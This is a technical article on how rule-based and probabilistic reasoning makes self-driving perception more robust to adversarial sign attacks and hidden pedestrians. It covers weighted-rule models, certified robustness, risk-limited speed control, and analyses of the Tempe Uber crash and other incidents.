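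The model is a factor graph in which every rule has a weight. For a yes-or-no question it gives each possible answer o the probability

P(o) ∝ exp( b(o) + w·[o = s] + Σᵢ wᵢ·[sᵢ implies o] + Σⱼ wⱼ·[o implies sⱼ] )

Here s is the output of the main model, the sᵢ are the outputs of the feature models in permissive rules, and the sⱼ are those in preventative rules. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The term b(o) is a starting preference for one answer or the other. When one compares the answers "yes" and "no", most of the terms cancel:

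log odds of a stop sign = b + w(2s − 1) + Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

The main model therefore adds w if it outputs "stop sign" and subtracts w otherwise. A detected octagon adds the weight of the permissive rule, and a missing octagon subtracts the weight of the preventative rule.

Suppose b is 0, the main model has a weight of 2 and each rule has a weight of 3. Stickers cause the main model to miss a stop sign, but the feature models detect the octagon. The log odds of a stop sign are −2 + 3 = 1, a probability of 73%, so the final answer is "stop sign". If the main model mistakes a rectangular speed-limit sign for a stop sign, the log odds are 2 − 3 = −1, a probability of 27%. The rules override the main model in both cases, but would not if their weights were 1.

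This is equivalent to Bayes' rule if the models' errors are independent given the true sign. Suppose an octagon model reports an octagon on 80% of stop signs and 5% of other signs. The likelihood ratio is then 16 for a detection and about 0.21 for no detection. The ideal weight is the natural logarithm of 16/0.21, or about 4.3, and the rest of the evidence goes into b.

### Learning the weights from simulated attacks

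Gürel and colleagues learn the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the correct labels of the training images most probable. With only clean training images, the main classifier is almost always right, so it receives a dominant weight and the rules never change an answer. They therefore add artificial examples in which they randomly flip the main classifier's output, so that the model has to give weight to the rules to get those examples right.

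The share of such examples acts as a prior for how often the main classifier is under attack. Gürel and colleagues tried eleven shares between 0% and 100% and reported results for the best one in each case, which was 80% for attacks computed directly against the main classifier, 40% for stickers and 20% for ordinary image corruption. These results are somewhat optimistic, because a car would have to use one setting without knowing which kind of attack or corruption it will face. With the share fixed at 50%, they still report consistent gains across 46 types of attack and corruption.

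### When the combination beats the main model

The group also proves that, under certain conditions, the combination is right more often than the main model alone, with accuracy averaged over normal and attacked images using weights. Each auxiliary model in the theorem has a truth rate α and a false rate ε. For an octagon model in a permissive rule, α is how often it reports an octagon on stop signs, and ε is how often it reports one on other signs. In a preventative rule, the informative output is "no octagon", so α is how often the model gives that output on other signs, and ε is how often it does so on stop signs.

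With n models of each kind, the theorem uses the quantity

γ = (a − ½ + sum of truth rates − sum of false rates) / (n + 1)

where a is the accuracy of the main model. For stop signs, the truth rates are those of the permissive models and the false rates are those of the preventative models. For other signs the roles are reversed, and γ is the smaller of the two results. The combination beats the main model if

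γ > √( 4/(n + 1) × ln(1/(1 − A)) )

on normal images and, separately, on attacked ones. A is the main model's average accuracy over both.

Suppose attackers have altered half of the images, and the main model is right on all the normal images but only 5% of the altered ones. A is then 52.5%. If every auxiliary model has a truth rate of 80% and a false rate of 10%, the condition holds once there are nine models of each kind.

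The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is hard to meet. The experiments use only one rule of each kind per sign. In the theorem's two-class setting, even perfect rules, if there were that few, would meet the condition only when the main model was right only a few per cent of the time. The theorem therefore does not predict the gains in the experiments.

The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true sign, both among normal images and among attacked ones. The log odds are then a sum of independent terms, which rarely strays far from its average when there are many terms, so wrong answers become rarer as the number of models grows. In a simplified case where the main model is uninformative, the inequality used in the proof limits the error rate to exp(−n(α − ε)²). With the rates above, ten models of each kind would err on at most about 0.7% of images.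 The published exponent is twice as large, apparently because the proof counts n independent outputs where there are 2n.

Now suppose that snow covers the sign in 2% of the images and makes every auxiliary model wrong. With ten models of each kind, the limit rises to about 2.7%, and adding more models can never bring the error rate below 2%. The formula treats the twenty wrong outputs as separate pieces of evidence, although they have a single cause. Adding snow as a third condition beside "normal" and "attacked" does not help, because the inequality would have to hold for snowy images too, where the truth rates are close to zero.

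### Tests on twelve kinds of sign

The experiments use 12 of the 43 sign types in a German collection of sign photographs, with 14,880 images for training and 3,888 for testing, each reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Writing rules for all 43 types would have taken much more work, so Gürel and colleagues picked frequent types that look clearly different. Six of the types, including stop and yield, have a border that no other type in the set has. For the other six, such as the speed limits of 20, 50 and 120, the permissive rule uses the digits or symbols inside the border.

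The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the main model is a standard network. In the attacks on pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, a program computes the most damaging change within a set limit for each value.

| Test | Main model alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Fog | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Changed brightness | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| Changed contrast | 57.6 | 72.4 |
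| Attack, up to 4 per pixel value | 67.3 | 85.4 |
| Attack, up to 8 per pixel value | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| Attack, up to 32 per pixel value | 3.6 | 26.1 |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5.0 | 87.5 |

The sticker result is the most striking, but it comes from only 40 stop signs with digitally added stickers. The strongest pixel attack still defeats the system on about three in four images.

On clean images, the rules lower accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, which means about 67 errors instead of 24. Whether they help overall depends on how often a car meets damaged images. With attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8, the rules raise overall accuracy once more than about 4% of all images are under attack. In fog, they gain only 1.9 points, so more than a third of the images would have to be foggy. Clean accuracy is identical to two decimal places in the tables for shares of 20% and 80%, although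 the share affects the weights. The clean and attacked accuracies in the tables may therefore come from different versions of the model.

The rules do more for a weaker main model. Training a network on attacked images can make it more robust, but usually lowers its accuracy on clean ones. One such network scored 84.5% on clean images, and the rules raised this to 94.7%. But under the strongest pixel attacks, computed on a stand-in copy of the main model, two of the networks trained on attacked images did slightly worse with the rules, by up to 2.7 points.

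These results do not show that the auxiliary models fail independently. All of them rely on the same program, GrabCut, to separate the sign from its background, and all except the digit reader use the same network design as the main model. If GrabCut selects the wrong region, every border and content model receives a wrong picture. GrabCut still works in the attacked images that the group displays, which explains much of the gain. But the direct attacks targeted only the main model, because the usual way of computing an attack does not work on parts of the pipeline. The group also trained a network to imitate the whole pipeline and attacked that. The rules still raised accuracy from 60.5% to 76.2% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8. None of the tests used an attack designed to mislead GrabCut.

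### Certifying the whole pipeline

An experiment tests only the attacks that researchers try. In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) seek a guarantee that covers every small change to an image. Their pipelines resemble KEMLP. Learned models, which they call sensors, output probabilities, and a graphical model combines these under logical rules. Researchers call such combinations of neural networks and explicit logic neuro-symbolic.

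Here, a pipeline is robust on a particular image if changing the image by at most C_I changes the final probability by at most C_E. The proof first bounds how much such a change can affect each sensor's output, then how much those effects can change the final probability.

For the sensors, Yang and colleagues use an existing method called randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and averages the sensor's outputs. If the average is p, a change of size C_I can move it only within the range

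Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) ± C_I/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A sensor at 95% can fall to 74% if C_I equals σ, and to 36% if C_I is twice as large.

A small example shows how such ranges pass through the reasoning step. Suppose a stop-sign classifier and an octagon model both output 95%. The graphical model gives a stop sign a probability of 99% if both outputs are true, 50% if only one is and 1% if neither is. With independent outputs p₁ and p₂, the final probability is

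0.01 + 0.49 × (p₁ + p₂)

or about 94%. If an attack can lower both outputs to 74%, the final probability stays at 74% or more, so no such attack can change the answer. If an attack can lower both to 36%, the final probability can drop to 36% and there is no guarantee. But if the larger attack affects only the classifier, the octagon model keeps the result at 65% or above.

This calculation is hard for large rule systems. The final probability is Z₁/(Z₀ + Z₁), where Z₁ is the total weight of all combinations of values in which the answer is "yes", and Z₀ is the total for "no". There are 2ⁿ combinations for n yes-or-no variables. Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is at least as hard as estimating this probability, so the check is #P-hard in general for a Markov logic network, which is a factor graph built from weighted logical rules. No fast general method is known for #P-hard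 problems.

The proof shows how a fast robustness checker would also solve the counting problem. The proof multiplies the weight of every "yes" combination by e^β, so the final probability becomes e^β·Z₁/(Z₀ + e^β·Z₁). This probability is most sensitive to small changes in β when it equals one half, which happens when e^β = Z₀/Z₁. Using the checker to find the most sensitive β would therefore give the ratio Z₀/Z₁.

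Yang and colleagues assume that the rule system is small or simple enough for exact calculation. They find the largest possible numerator and the smallest possible denominator of the fraction, with correction terms that narrow the gap. There may be no single attack that produces both extremes, so the limit is valid but can be wider than necessary. They also give a procedure for calculating exact limits for Bayesian networks shaped as binary trees.

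### Stable answers that are wrong

The main experiment uses photographs of primates. Eighteen sensors recognise animals such as gorillas and gibbons, and seven recognise broader groups such as apes. The rules state which groups contain which animals and which labels exclude each other. The table shows results for σ = 0.5 as percentages of predictions.

| Attack size C_I | Sensors attacked | Stable and correct, with rules | Stable but wrong, with rules | Stable and correct, without rules |
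|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 82.9 | 11.6 | 47.6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55.8 | 8.1 | 46.4 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 73.1 | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 26.2 | 6.9 | 15.8 |

A prediction is "stable" if the method proves that no attack of the given size on the given share of sensors can change it. The rules greatly increase the number of predictions that are both correct and stable, but they also make some wrong predictions stable. Without rules, every stable prediction was correct. With rules, about one in eight stable predictions was wrong for attacks of size 0.5 on a tenth of the sensors. Yang and colleagues write that domain knowledge often makes a certified result more likely to be true, but this table does not support that.

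Robustness only requires that the output for an altered image match the output for the original, so a robust program can still be wrong. A program that output "no stop sign" for every image would be perfectly robust. If the output for the original image is wrong, a proof of robustness guarantees the same error for every altered image it covers.

The primate experiment attacks at most half of the sensors. In a car whose feature models all use the same camera image, a sticker or a patch of glare can affect every model. The certificate then has to allow for changes in all the outputs, and the benefit of the rules was already shrinking when 50% of the sensors were attacked. The comparison may also overstate that benefit. The figures without rules hardly change with the share of attacked sensors, which suggests that they were calculated as if a model were under attack in every case.

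*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) made this approach practical for larger rule systems by training a neural network to approximate the reasoning step. It certifies the pipeline as a whole. In a test on the same 12 types of road sign, with 20 feature models and 58 rules, 84.4% of the answers were correct and provably stable under changes of size 0.4, compared with 83.3% for the best method without rules. For photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with changes of size 2.0, the figures were 61.8% and 36.0%.

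The difference probably depends partly on how much the rules add. The animal system has 1,562 rules about attributes, or about 31 per animal, while the sign system has 44, or fewer than four per sign. The methods without rules were also already good at recognising signs. The changes considered are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.4 spread evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image alters each value by less than 0.01. A sticker usually alters an image much more, so this certificate would not cover it.

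### Rules for a whole scene

Rules can also relate different parts of a road scene. Adilova and colleagues (2021) use soft-logic rules for segmentation, the task of labelling every region of an image as road, car, person and so on. In probabilistic soft logic, a statement has a truth value anywhere between 0 and 1. The rule "A implies B" is satisfied if B is at least as true as A, and otherwise it is violated by A − B. The software searches for truth values that stay close to the network's scores while keeping the weighted violations small. This is much easier than summing over all combinations of labels, because the search cannot get stuck at a false optimum.

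A rule might require every cyclist to have a bicycle underneath. If a network scores one region 0.9 for "cyclist" and the region below it 0.3 for "bicycle", the scores violate the rule by 0.6. If the software squares all deviations and weights them equally, the best compromise is 0.7 for the cyclist and 0.5 for the bicycle. The correction is the same whether the network missed a bicycle or misclassified a pedestrian as a cyclist, because the rule measures only the disagreement between the two labels. A truth value of 0.7 is also not a 70% probability, so a planner cannot use it directly to weigh the consequences of mistakes.

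*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) uses strict rules instead. It adds 243 constraints to an existing collection of 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Every box around a road user or traffic light in these videos has labels for the agent, its actions and its location, drawn from a list of 41. Most of the constraints (214) state that two labels exclude each other, such as a red and a green light. Others connect actions to agents, for example "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist".

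The group kept only constraints that every label in the collection satisfied. It left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people sometimes cross elsewhere, and a strict rule would have given those cases zero probability. The test also removed the sensible rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some incorrect human labels violated it. A constraint that passes the test holds for these 22 videos but may not hold on all roads.

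Giunchiglia and colleagues then trained six existing types of video network on the labelled videos without giving them the constraints. Each network scores every label, and a label counts as predicted if its score is above a threshold. More than 90% of the predictions broke at least one constraint at the most favourable threshold, 0.1, and 99% did at 0.9. A prediction with no labels breaks two constraints, because each box must have an agent and a location or traffic light. Missing labels are less alarming than contradictions such as a light that is both red and green, and they probably account for more of the violations at high thresholds.

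The group tried penalizing the network for violations during training and using software to correct its output afterwards so that it satisfied every constraint. The best network used both methods, and the share of its predictions that violated a constraint fell from at least 92% to zero. Its mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines missed and false detections over several classes, rose only from 30.8 to 31.8, so detection remained poor.

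### Why a consistent answer can be false

Forty-one yes-or-no labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations. The ROAD-R constraints permit only 4,985,868 of them, less than 0.001%, but that is still about as many as 22 unrestricted labels would allow. Each box has only one correct set of labels, so nearly all the permitted sets are wrong for it. A red light labelled "green" satisfies every constraint, as does a bus labelled "car". Yang and colleagues mention a similar limit in their primate system. If an attack completely fools the gorilla sensor, the rules may not be enough to distinguish gorillas from orangutans and chimpanzees, because all three are great apes.

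Correcting an output can hide a useful warning. Suppose a light is red, and a network scores it 0.55 for "red" and 0.60 for "green". Both scores are above a threshold of 0.5, so the prediction breaks the constraint that a light cannot be both. If the software drops the lower score, the result is "green", which is consistent but wrong. The correction also removes the contradiction, which was evidence that the network had not recognised the light reliably.

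A probability model can apply the same constraint while preserving the uncertainty. Treating the two scores as independent probabilities and excluding the case in which both are true gives about 33% for red, 40% for green and 27% for neither. A cautious planner would not enter the junction with these probabilities. A robustness check can also calculate how much they could change. If an attack can move each score by at most 0.05, the probability of red stays between about 26% and 40%. With only two labels, these limits can be found by evaluating the formula at the ends of the two score ranges. The limits are correct for this model and these scores, but the probabilities are reliable only if the scores are calibrated.

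A rule can also be false where the car is driving. In Japan, stop signs are red triangles that point downwards. With the weights from the first example, a main model that correctly recognises such a sign adds 2 to the log odds, and the missing octagon subtracts 3. The probability of a stop sign falls to 27%, although every model has worked correctly. The weights come from training images in which the rule always held, so they don't account for places where it is false. Even where the rule is true, it concerns the sign's shape, not whether drivers must obey it. A picture of a stop sign on the back of a lorry has the right border and lettering, but drivers don't have to stop for it.

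Finally, the ROAD-R constraints apply to each box that the detector draws, so a pedestrian that the detector misses violates none of them. A detector that drew no boxes on a crowded street would satisfy all 243 constraints.

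## Estimating whether a hidden pedestrian is there

A car's sensors can't detect a person hidden behind a parked van. The detector returns no result whether or not anyone is there, so a missing detection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the posterior equals the prior, which has to come entirely from context.

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child ran out from behind a tall SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The SUV hid the child from the car, but other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had used "appropriate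 caution" in those surroundings, according to HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe*.

### A formula with five cues

Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving*, use a logistic function to turn such surroundings into a probability that someone will emerge:

P(emergence) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

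s = w₀ + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃d₁ + w₄d₂ + w₅d₃

Here n₁ is the density of parked cars and n₂ is the density of visible pedestrians. The distances to the crosswalk, the nearest parked car and the nearest visible pedestrian are d₁, d₂ and d₃. All five cues are scaled, and a distance of 1 is the limit of the sensors' range. The sum s is the log odds of emergence. The group chose the weights heuristically, and the paper does not list their values.

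In this example, the constant w₀ is −2 and the weights on n₁, n₂, d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 1.5, 2, −1.5, −1 and −1.5, all invented for illustration. For a street with n₁ = 0.5, n₂ = 0.2, no crosswalk in range (d₁ = 1), d₂ = 0.2 and d₃ = 0.6, the log odds of a hidden pedestrian are −3.45, a probability of about 3.1%. With a crosswalk nearby (d₁ = 0.2) and nothing else changed, the log odds rise by 1.2 and the probability becomes about 9.5%.

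The crosswalk multiplies the odds by 3.3 here, whatever the other cues are. But people gather at crosswalks, so a crosswalk often comes with a high density of visible pedestrians, and the formula may count the same evidence twice. Fitting the weights to data from recorded streets would account for this overlap, while choosing them by hand may not.

When the car cannot observe a cue, the software sets densities to 0 and distances to 1. With the weights above, a car that sees none of the cues gets a probability of about 0.25%, so the estimate never reaches zero. However, these defaults treat a crosswalk hidden by a lorry as if it did not exist. In the example, hiding the crosswalk would lower the probability from 9.5% back to 3.1%.

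The car evaluates the formula at points along the road ahead, up to its comfortable stopping distance. It compares the highest value with thresholds, which differ between the stretch where even full braking would be too late and the stretch beyond it. If the value is above a threshold, the car drives at a set fraction of the speed limit.

Koç and colleagues tested this in their own simulation of a straight road with a 30 km/h limit. On moderately crowded streets, the car completed 986 of 1,000 runs successfully. A car that ignored hidden areas completed 652 at a constant 30 km/h and 916 at 20 km/h. A third version, which slowed to 10 km/h near crosswalks, completed 856. The group did not report travel times, so the advantage may come partly from driving more slowly overall. The results also do not show how often someone emerged where the formula gave a 10% chance, so it is unknown how well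 calibrated the estimate is.

### Learning the cues from video

*Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians in Road Scenes using Human-like Reasoning* (Melo, Martín and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset called OccluRoads to learn how cues relate to hidden pedestrians. The dataset contains 40 clips filmed from a car in Spain and 59 from the CARLA driving simulator, where real people controlled the pedestrians through virtual reality.

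The software first converts the labels of each video frame into short facts, such as "road scene, includes, decelerating vehicle", and links them in a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them. A learned model then gives each thing and relation a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts the numbers until true facts score higher than deliberately corrupted ones. Finally, the software uses these scores as probabilities in Bayes' rule to estimate how likely the scene is to contain a hidden pedestrian, given evidence such as a zebra crossing, roadside vegetation and a nearby car slowing down with its brake lights on. The prediction is for 30 frames, or 1.2 seconds, later.

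The method reaches an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of hidden pedestrians that the method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The knowledge graph achieved a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.93. Two neural networks that received only the images scored 0.49 and 0.51. This comparison gives the knowledge graph an advantage, because people had labelled the zebra crossings, lanes and surroundings. A car would have to recognise these itself and would sometimes get them wrong.

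"Hidden" also has a broad meaning in this dataset. A frame counts as showing a hidden pedestrian if a human checker found someone in it and a standard detector found no one, so some of these people are partly visible.

The group trained on 32 real and 50 simulated clips and tested on 8 real and 9 simulated ones. All the real clips come from Spain, so the score is little evidence of how well the method would work in cities where drivers brake later or people cross in different places. The only evidence about unfamiliar conditions comes from training on one kind of video and testing on the other. On simulated clips, recall was 0.94 after training on simulated video but only 0.68 after training on real video. For training on simulated video and testing on real video, the paper lists an F1 of 0.89 in one table and 0.80 in another.

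Even if the cues worked equally well in a new city, F1 would change with the share of frames that have a hidden pedestrian. About 28% of the OccluRoads frames without a visible pedestrian have a hidden one. If the test clips had the same mix, a precision of 0.89 would imply false alarms in about 4.5% of the empty frames. In a city where only 1% of frames have a hidden pedestrian, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 0.17 and an F1 of about 0.29.

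The choice of streets can also distort what the model learns about a cue. OccluRoads has only 29 clips without pedestrians, and zebra crossings are more common in these than in the clips with pedestrians. A model trained on this dataset could learn that a crossing makes a hidden pedestrian less likely.

### Another driver's brakes

In OccluRoads, vehicle behaviour was a much better cue than crossings or vegetation. A driver in the next lane can often see a pedestrian whom their car hides from the autonomous vehicle. *People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) treats this driver as an additional sensor. Its model learns how probable each driving action is for each pedestrian position, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate from an observed action how likely a pedestrian is to be in each hidden position.

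Suppose drivers slow down 90% of the time when they see a pedestrian and 10% of the time when they don't. Seeing a car slow down then multiplies the odds of a hidden pedestrian by 9, and seeing it keep going divides them by 9. These factors are only correct if every driver has a clear view and is paying attention. If half of the drivers can't see the spot or are looking at a phone, slowing down multiplies the odds by 5, and keeping going divides them by only 1.8.

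Afolabi and colleagues first tested the idea with five people, who drove towards a crosswalk 1,440 times in a driving simulator. A pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop in half of the trials. The software divided the hidden area into cells and estimated which were occupied. When it included the driver's actions, the average difference between its estimate and the true map fell from 1.085 to 0.169, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match.

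The results on real video were weaker. The group used 346 short clips of drivers meeting pedestrians and measured the probability the model assigned to the pedestrian's true position. That probability was 0.064 when the model had no information about the driver.

| Driver's action | Probability at the true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Decelerating | 0.080 |
| Accelerating | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
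| Moving fast | 0.002 |

A stopped car made the true position four times as probable, but a decelerating car, which gives an earlier warning, hardly helped. When the driver was moving fast, the model reduced the probability at the true position by a factor of 32, from 0.064 to 0.002. Afolabi and colleagues explain that constant speed reveals little about hidden obstacles and that their data contain few such cases. But with little information, the probability should stay near 0.064, so the drop means that the model confidently predicted the wrong place. The test also measures only how well the model estimates where a pedestrian is, not whether one is there, because every sample contained one.

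### Assuming that someone is there

The rival approach does not estimate how likely a hidden pedestrian is. It assumes that someone may step out of every hidden area, and it limits the car's speed so that it can always stop in time. If a person comes into view at distance d, the car first covers v × t during its reaction time t and then needs v²/(2a) to brake at a constant deceleration a. The highest safe speed v satisfies

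v × t + v²/(2a) = d

With 10 m to stop, a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², this becomes v² + 6v − 120 = 0, so v is about 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h. The table gives the limit for other distances and for a slippery road, where the car can brake only half as hard.

| Distance at which the person appears | Limit at 6 m/s² | Limit at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 10 km/h | 8 km/h |
| 5 m | 19 km/h | 15 km/h |
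| 10 m | 30 km/h | 23 km/h |
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 34 km/h |

The same formula gives a rough idea of what a lower speed would have changed in Santa Monica. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 8.0 m to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph and 8.6 m to stop. From 16 mph, it would have stopped within the 8.0 m. Waymo's actual reaction time and braking may have been different, and the calculation leaves out the child's movement. Waymo compared its car with an attentive human driver, who according to its model would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

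Taken literally, the worst-case rule would bring traffic almost to a halt. A child running at 3 m/s from behind a car parked 1.5 m from the vehicle's path enters that path after half a second, before the brakes take effect. If the child could emerge 2 m ahead, the vehicle's speed is limited to 10 km/h, and the limit approaches zero as the vehicle draws level with that point. Worst-case methods therefore assume that hidden road users will not behave in certain ways. The method in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) guarantees that the car avoids hidden road users who comply with the traffic rules, provided that it detects everything in its line of sight. This guarantee may not cover a child who runs into the road without looking. Koç and colleagues object to this kind of guarantee because the assumed limits on other people's behaviour may be too cautious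 in some cases and too weak in others.

A car can be less cautious under the worst-case rule if it remembers what it has seen. In *Foresee the Unseen*, Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues track every state that a hidden road user could be in, given earlier observations. If a gap was empty a second ago and is now out of view, only someone who could have reached it within that second can be there. Nyberg and colleagues add planning for what the car will see next. Their planner follows the most likely future, in which nobody appears, while keeping a safe response ready for the worst case. The car therefore does not have to brake now for a person it would still see in time to respond safely.

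The probabilistic model in *Navigation under uncertainty* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also updates its estimates as the car sees more of a hidden area. It gives each possible hidden pedestrian a yes-or-no variable for whether the person exists. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone is standing in the area, with all positions equally likely. If the car then sees that half of the area is empty, the chance falls to about 1%. The paper illustrates this part of the model on Waymo recordings but does not measure its accuracy.

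### A limit on the risk

Some researchers try to allow higher speeds than the worst-case rule does while still limiting the danger. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) require Ψ, the probability of driving without a collision over a set period, to stay at or above 1 − ε, where ε is the risk the designer chooses to tolerate.

To estimate Ψ, the software simulates many drives from the car's current position and speed. Pedestrians step out at random times, and the car brakes when it sees one. Ψ is the share of drives without a collision. The controller then has to keep the rate at which Ψ changes above a limit:

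dΨ/dt ≥ −η × (Ψ − (1 − ε))

where η is a constant between 0 and 1. If Ψ is above the required level, it may fall slowly. If it is below that level, it has to rise.

Suppose the required level is 0.90, Ψ is 0.88 and η is 0.2 per second. Ψ then has to rise by at least 0.004 per second. If approaching the crossing lowers Ψ by 0.02 per second, and each additional metre per second of speed lowers it by 0.05, the acceleration u must satisfy −0.05u − 0.02 ≥ 0.004. The car therefore has to brake at a minimum of 0.48 m/s², which is gentle. Because the condition is a linear limit on acceleration, the software can easily find the permitted value closest to the one it would normally choose.

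The group proves that the probability of safety, Ψ, stays at or above 1 − ε if it starts there and the car meets the condition at every moment. The published algorithm applies the condition only after Ψ has reached or fallen below that level, so Ψ could drop slightly too low between steps.

The experiments took place in the CARLA simulator, at a junction where a parked truck hid the pedestrians. The table shows the travel time and the share of 50 trials without a collision. "Simple braking" brakes with a fixed force for a quarter of a second whenever the estimated risk is above zero. "Worst-case planning" is an existing method that assumes pedestrians are hidden at the truck.

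| Start and required level | Limit on risk | Simple braking | Worst-case planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m away at 2 m/s, 0.90 | 0.98, 26.9 s | 1.00, 55.5 s | 0.94, 38.3 s |
| 120 m away at 6 m/s, 0.95 | 0.98, 23.5 s | 0.98, 31.4 s | 0.90, 29.2 s |
| 60 m away at 2 m/s, 0.90 | 1.00, 11.2 s | 0.98, 22.6 s | 0.82, 27.5 s |

The risk limit cut travel time by a quarter to a half compared with simple braking and was about as safe. The worst-case planner had some collisions, though it should have had none. Wang, Jia and colleagues attribute them to an inaccurate model of the car's own motion, which shows that a worst-case guarantee also depends on assumptions unrelated to pedestrians.

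Fifty trials are too few to demonstrate a low risk, because even 50 without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 6%. A required level of 0.95 also permits a collision in one drive out of 20, far too many for a public road. A realistic limit might be one in a million, and checking it by simulation would take many millions of drives for every combination of position and speed. A faster option is to calculate the risk with a Bayesian network while the car is driving, as Yamada, Honda and colleagues proposed in 2023.

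However the limit is calculated, it depends on assumptions about pedestrians. In these experiments, the first pedestrian sets out within ten seconds, most often after about 1.5 seconds, and later ones follow at intervals centred on six seconds. All of them start from the same place and walk at exactly 1 m/s. Koç and colleagues based their simulated pedestrians on measured walking speeds, with an average of 1.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s, so about four in five of them walk faster than 1 m/s. Wang, Jia and colleagues show that their car drives differently when given other arrival times, but they report no test in which the assumed times were wrong.

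### When the frequencies are wrong

The frequencies have to come from somewhere. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Potential risk assessment for safe driving of autonomous vehicles under occluded vision*, base the prior in their dynamic Bayesian network on published observations of pedestrians. For a stationary obstacle and a road with one lane in each direction, no central divider and no crosswalk, the probability that someone crosses from the hidden area is

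0.4 × (1 − e^(−ω))

where ω is the average number of pedestrians who arrive per second. The second factor is the probability that at least one person arrives within a second, if people arrive independently of one another. The 0.4 is the share who cross where they are not supposed to. It is close to the 42% that one study observed on main roads in Changsha, China. A study near Michigan State University, which the group also cites, found that more than 90% of people used the crosswalk. The two studies may not have counted in the same way, but a car that took the Michigan figure to Changsha would have a prior about four times too low. And if the car counts no pedestrians at all, ω is zero and so is the prior, which no later evidence can then raise.

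If the estimated frequency is wrong, the collision risk is wrong by the same factor. Suppose the designers allow one collision per 100,000 passes of a parked van and believe that someone steps out on one pass in 1,000. The car may then drive at a speed at which it would hit 1% of those people. If someone actually steps out on one pass in 100, as might happen outside a school in the morning, the risk is one in 10,000, ten times the limit. The worst-case speed does not depend on how often people step out, so this error would not affect it.

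That is the main argument for the worst-case rule. Engineers can measure, or at least state openly, its assumptions about distances, braking and how fast a pedestrian can move, and they do not need to re-estimate them for every city and hour. The argument against it is the delay. A kilometre of street lined with parked vans takes six minutes at 10 km/h instead of two at 30 km/h, and on most passes nobody is behind any of the vans. Passengers and other drivers may not accept this, and a designer who relaxes the rule to keep traffic moving has to decide which pedestrians it will no longer cover. A probabilistic limit makes that decision explicit and lets the car slow down most where people are most likely to appear.

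A risk model learned from data still needs correct frequencies. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) combines a model of risk over space and time with a program that generates adversarial, or deliberately difficult, scenarios. These can include dangerous situations that are rare in recordings. But if pedestrians step out more often in the generated scenarios than on real streets, the frequencies must be corrected before they can be used as priors.

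A car could treat the worst-case speed as an upper limit and use the context estimate only to lower that limit. A wrong frequency could then never make the car exceed the worst-case speed, but the car would lose the time that the probabilistic limit was meant to save.

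## Crashes in which the system assumed the wrong scene

Wrong predictions about other road users have contributed to crashes. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to predict that she would walk into its path. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a bus that its software had predicted would keep moving. Later that year, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle.

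The crashes show how built-in expectations can fail, whether engineers store them as probabilities, as rules or in a neural network. Official documents describe how each system behaved but do not show that any used explicit Bayesian priors, so the crashes do not test the probability models described so far.

### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, 380 feet (116 m) from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself towards her at about 44 mph, with one human operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software recorded. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

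| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
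| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
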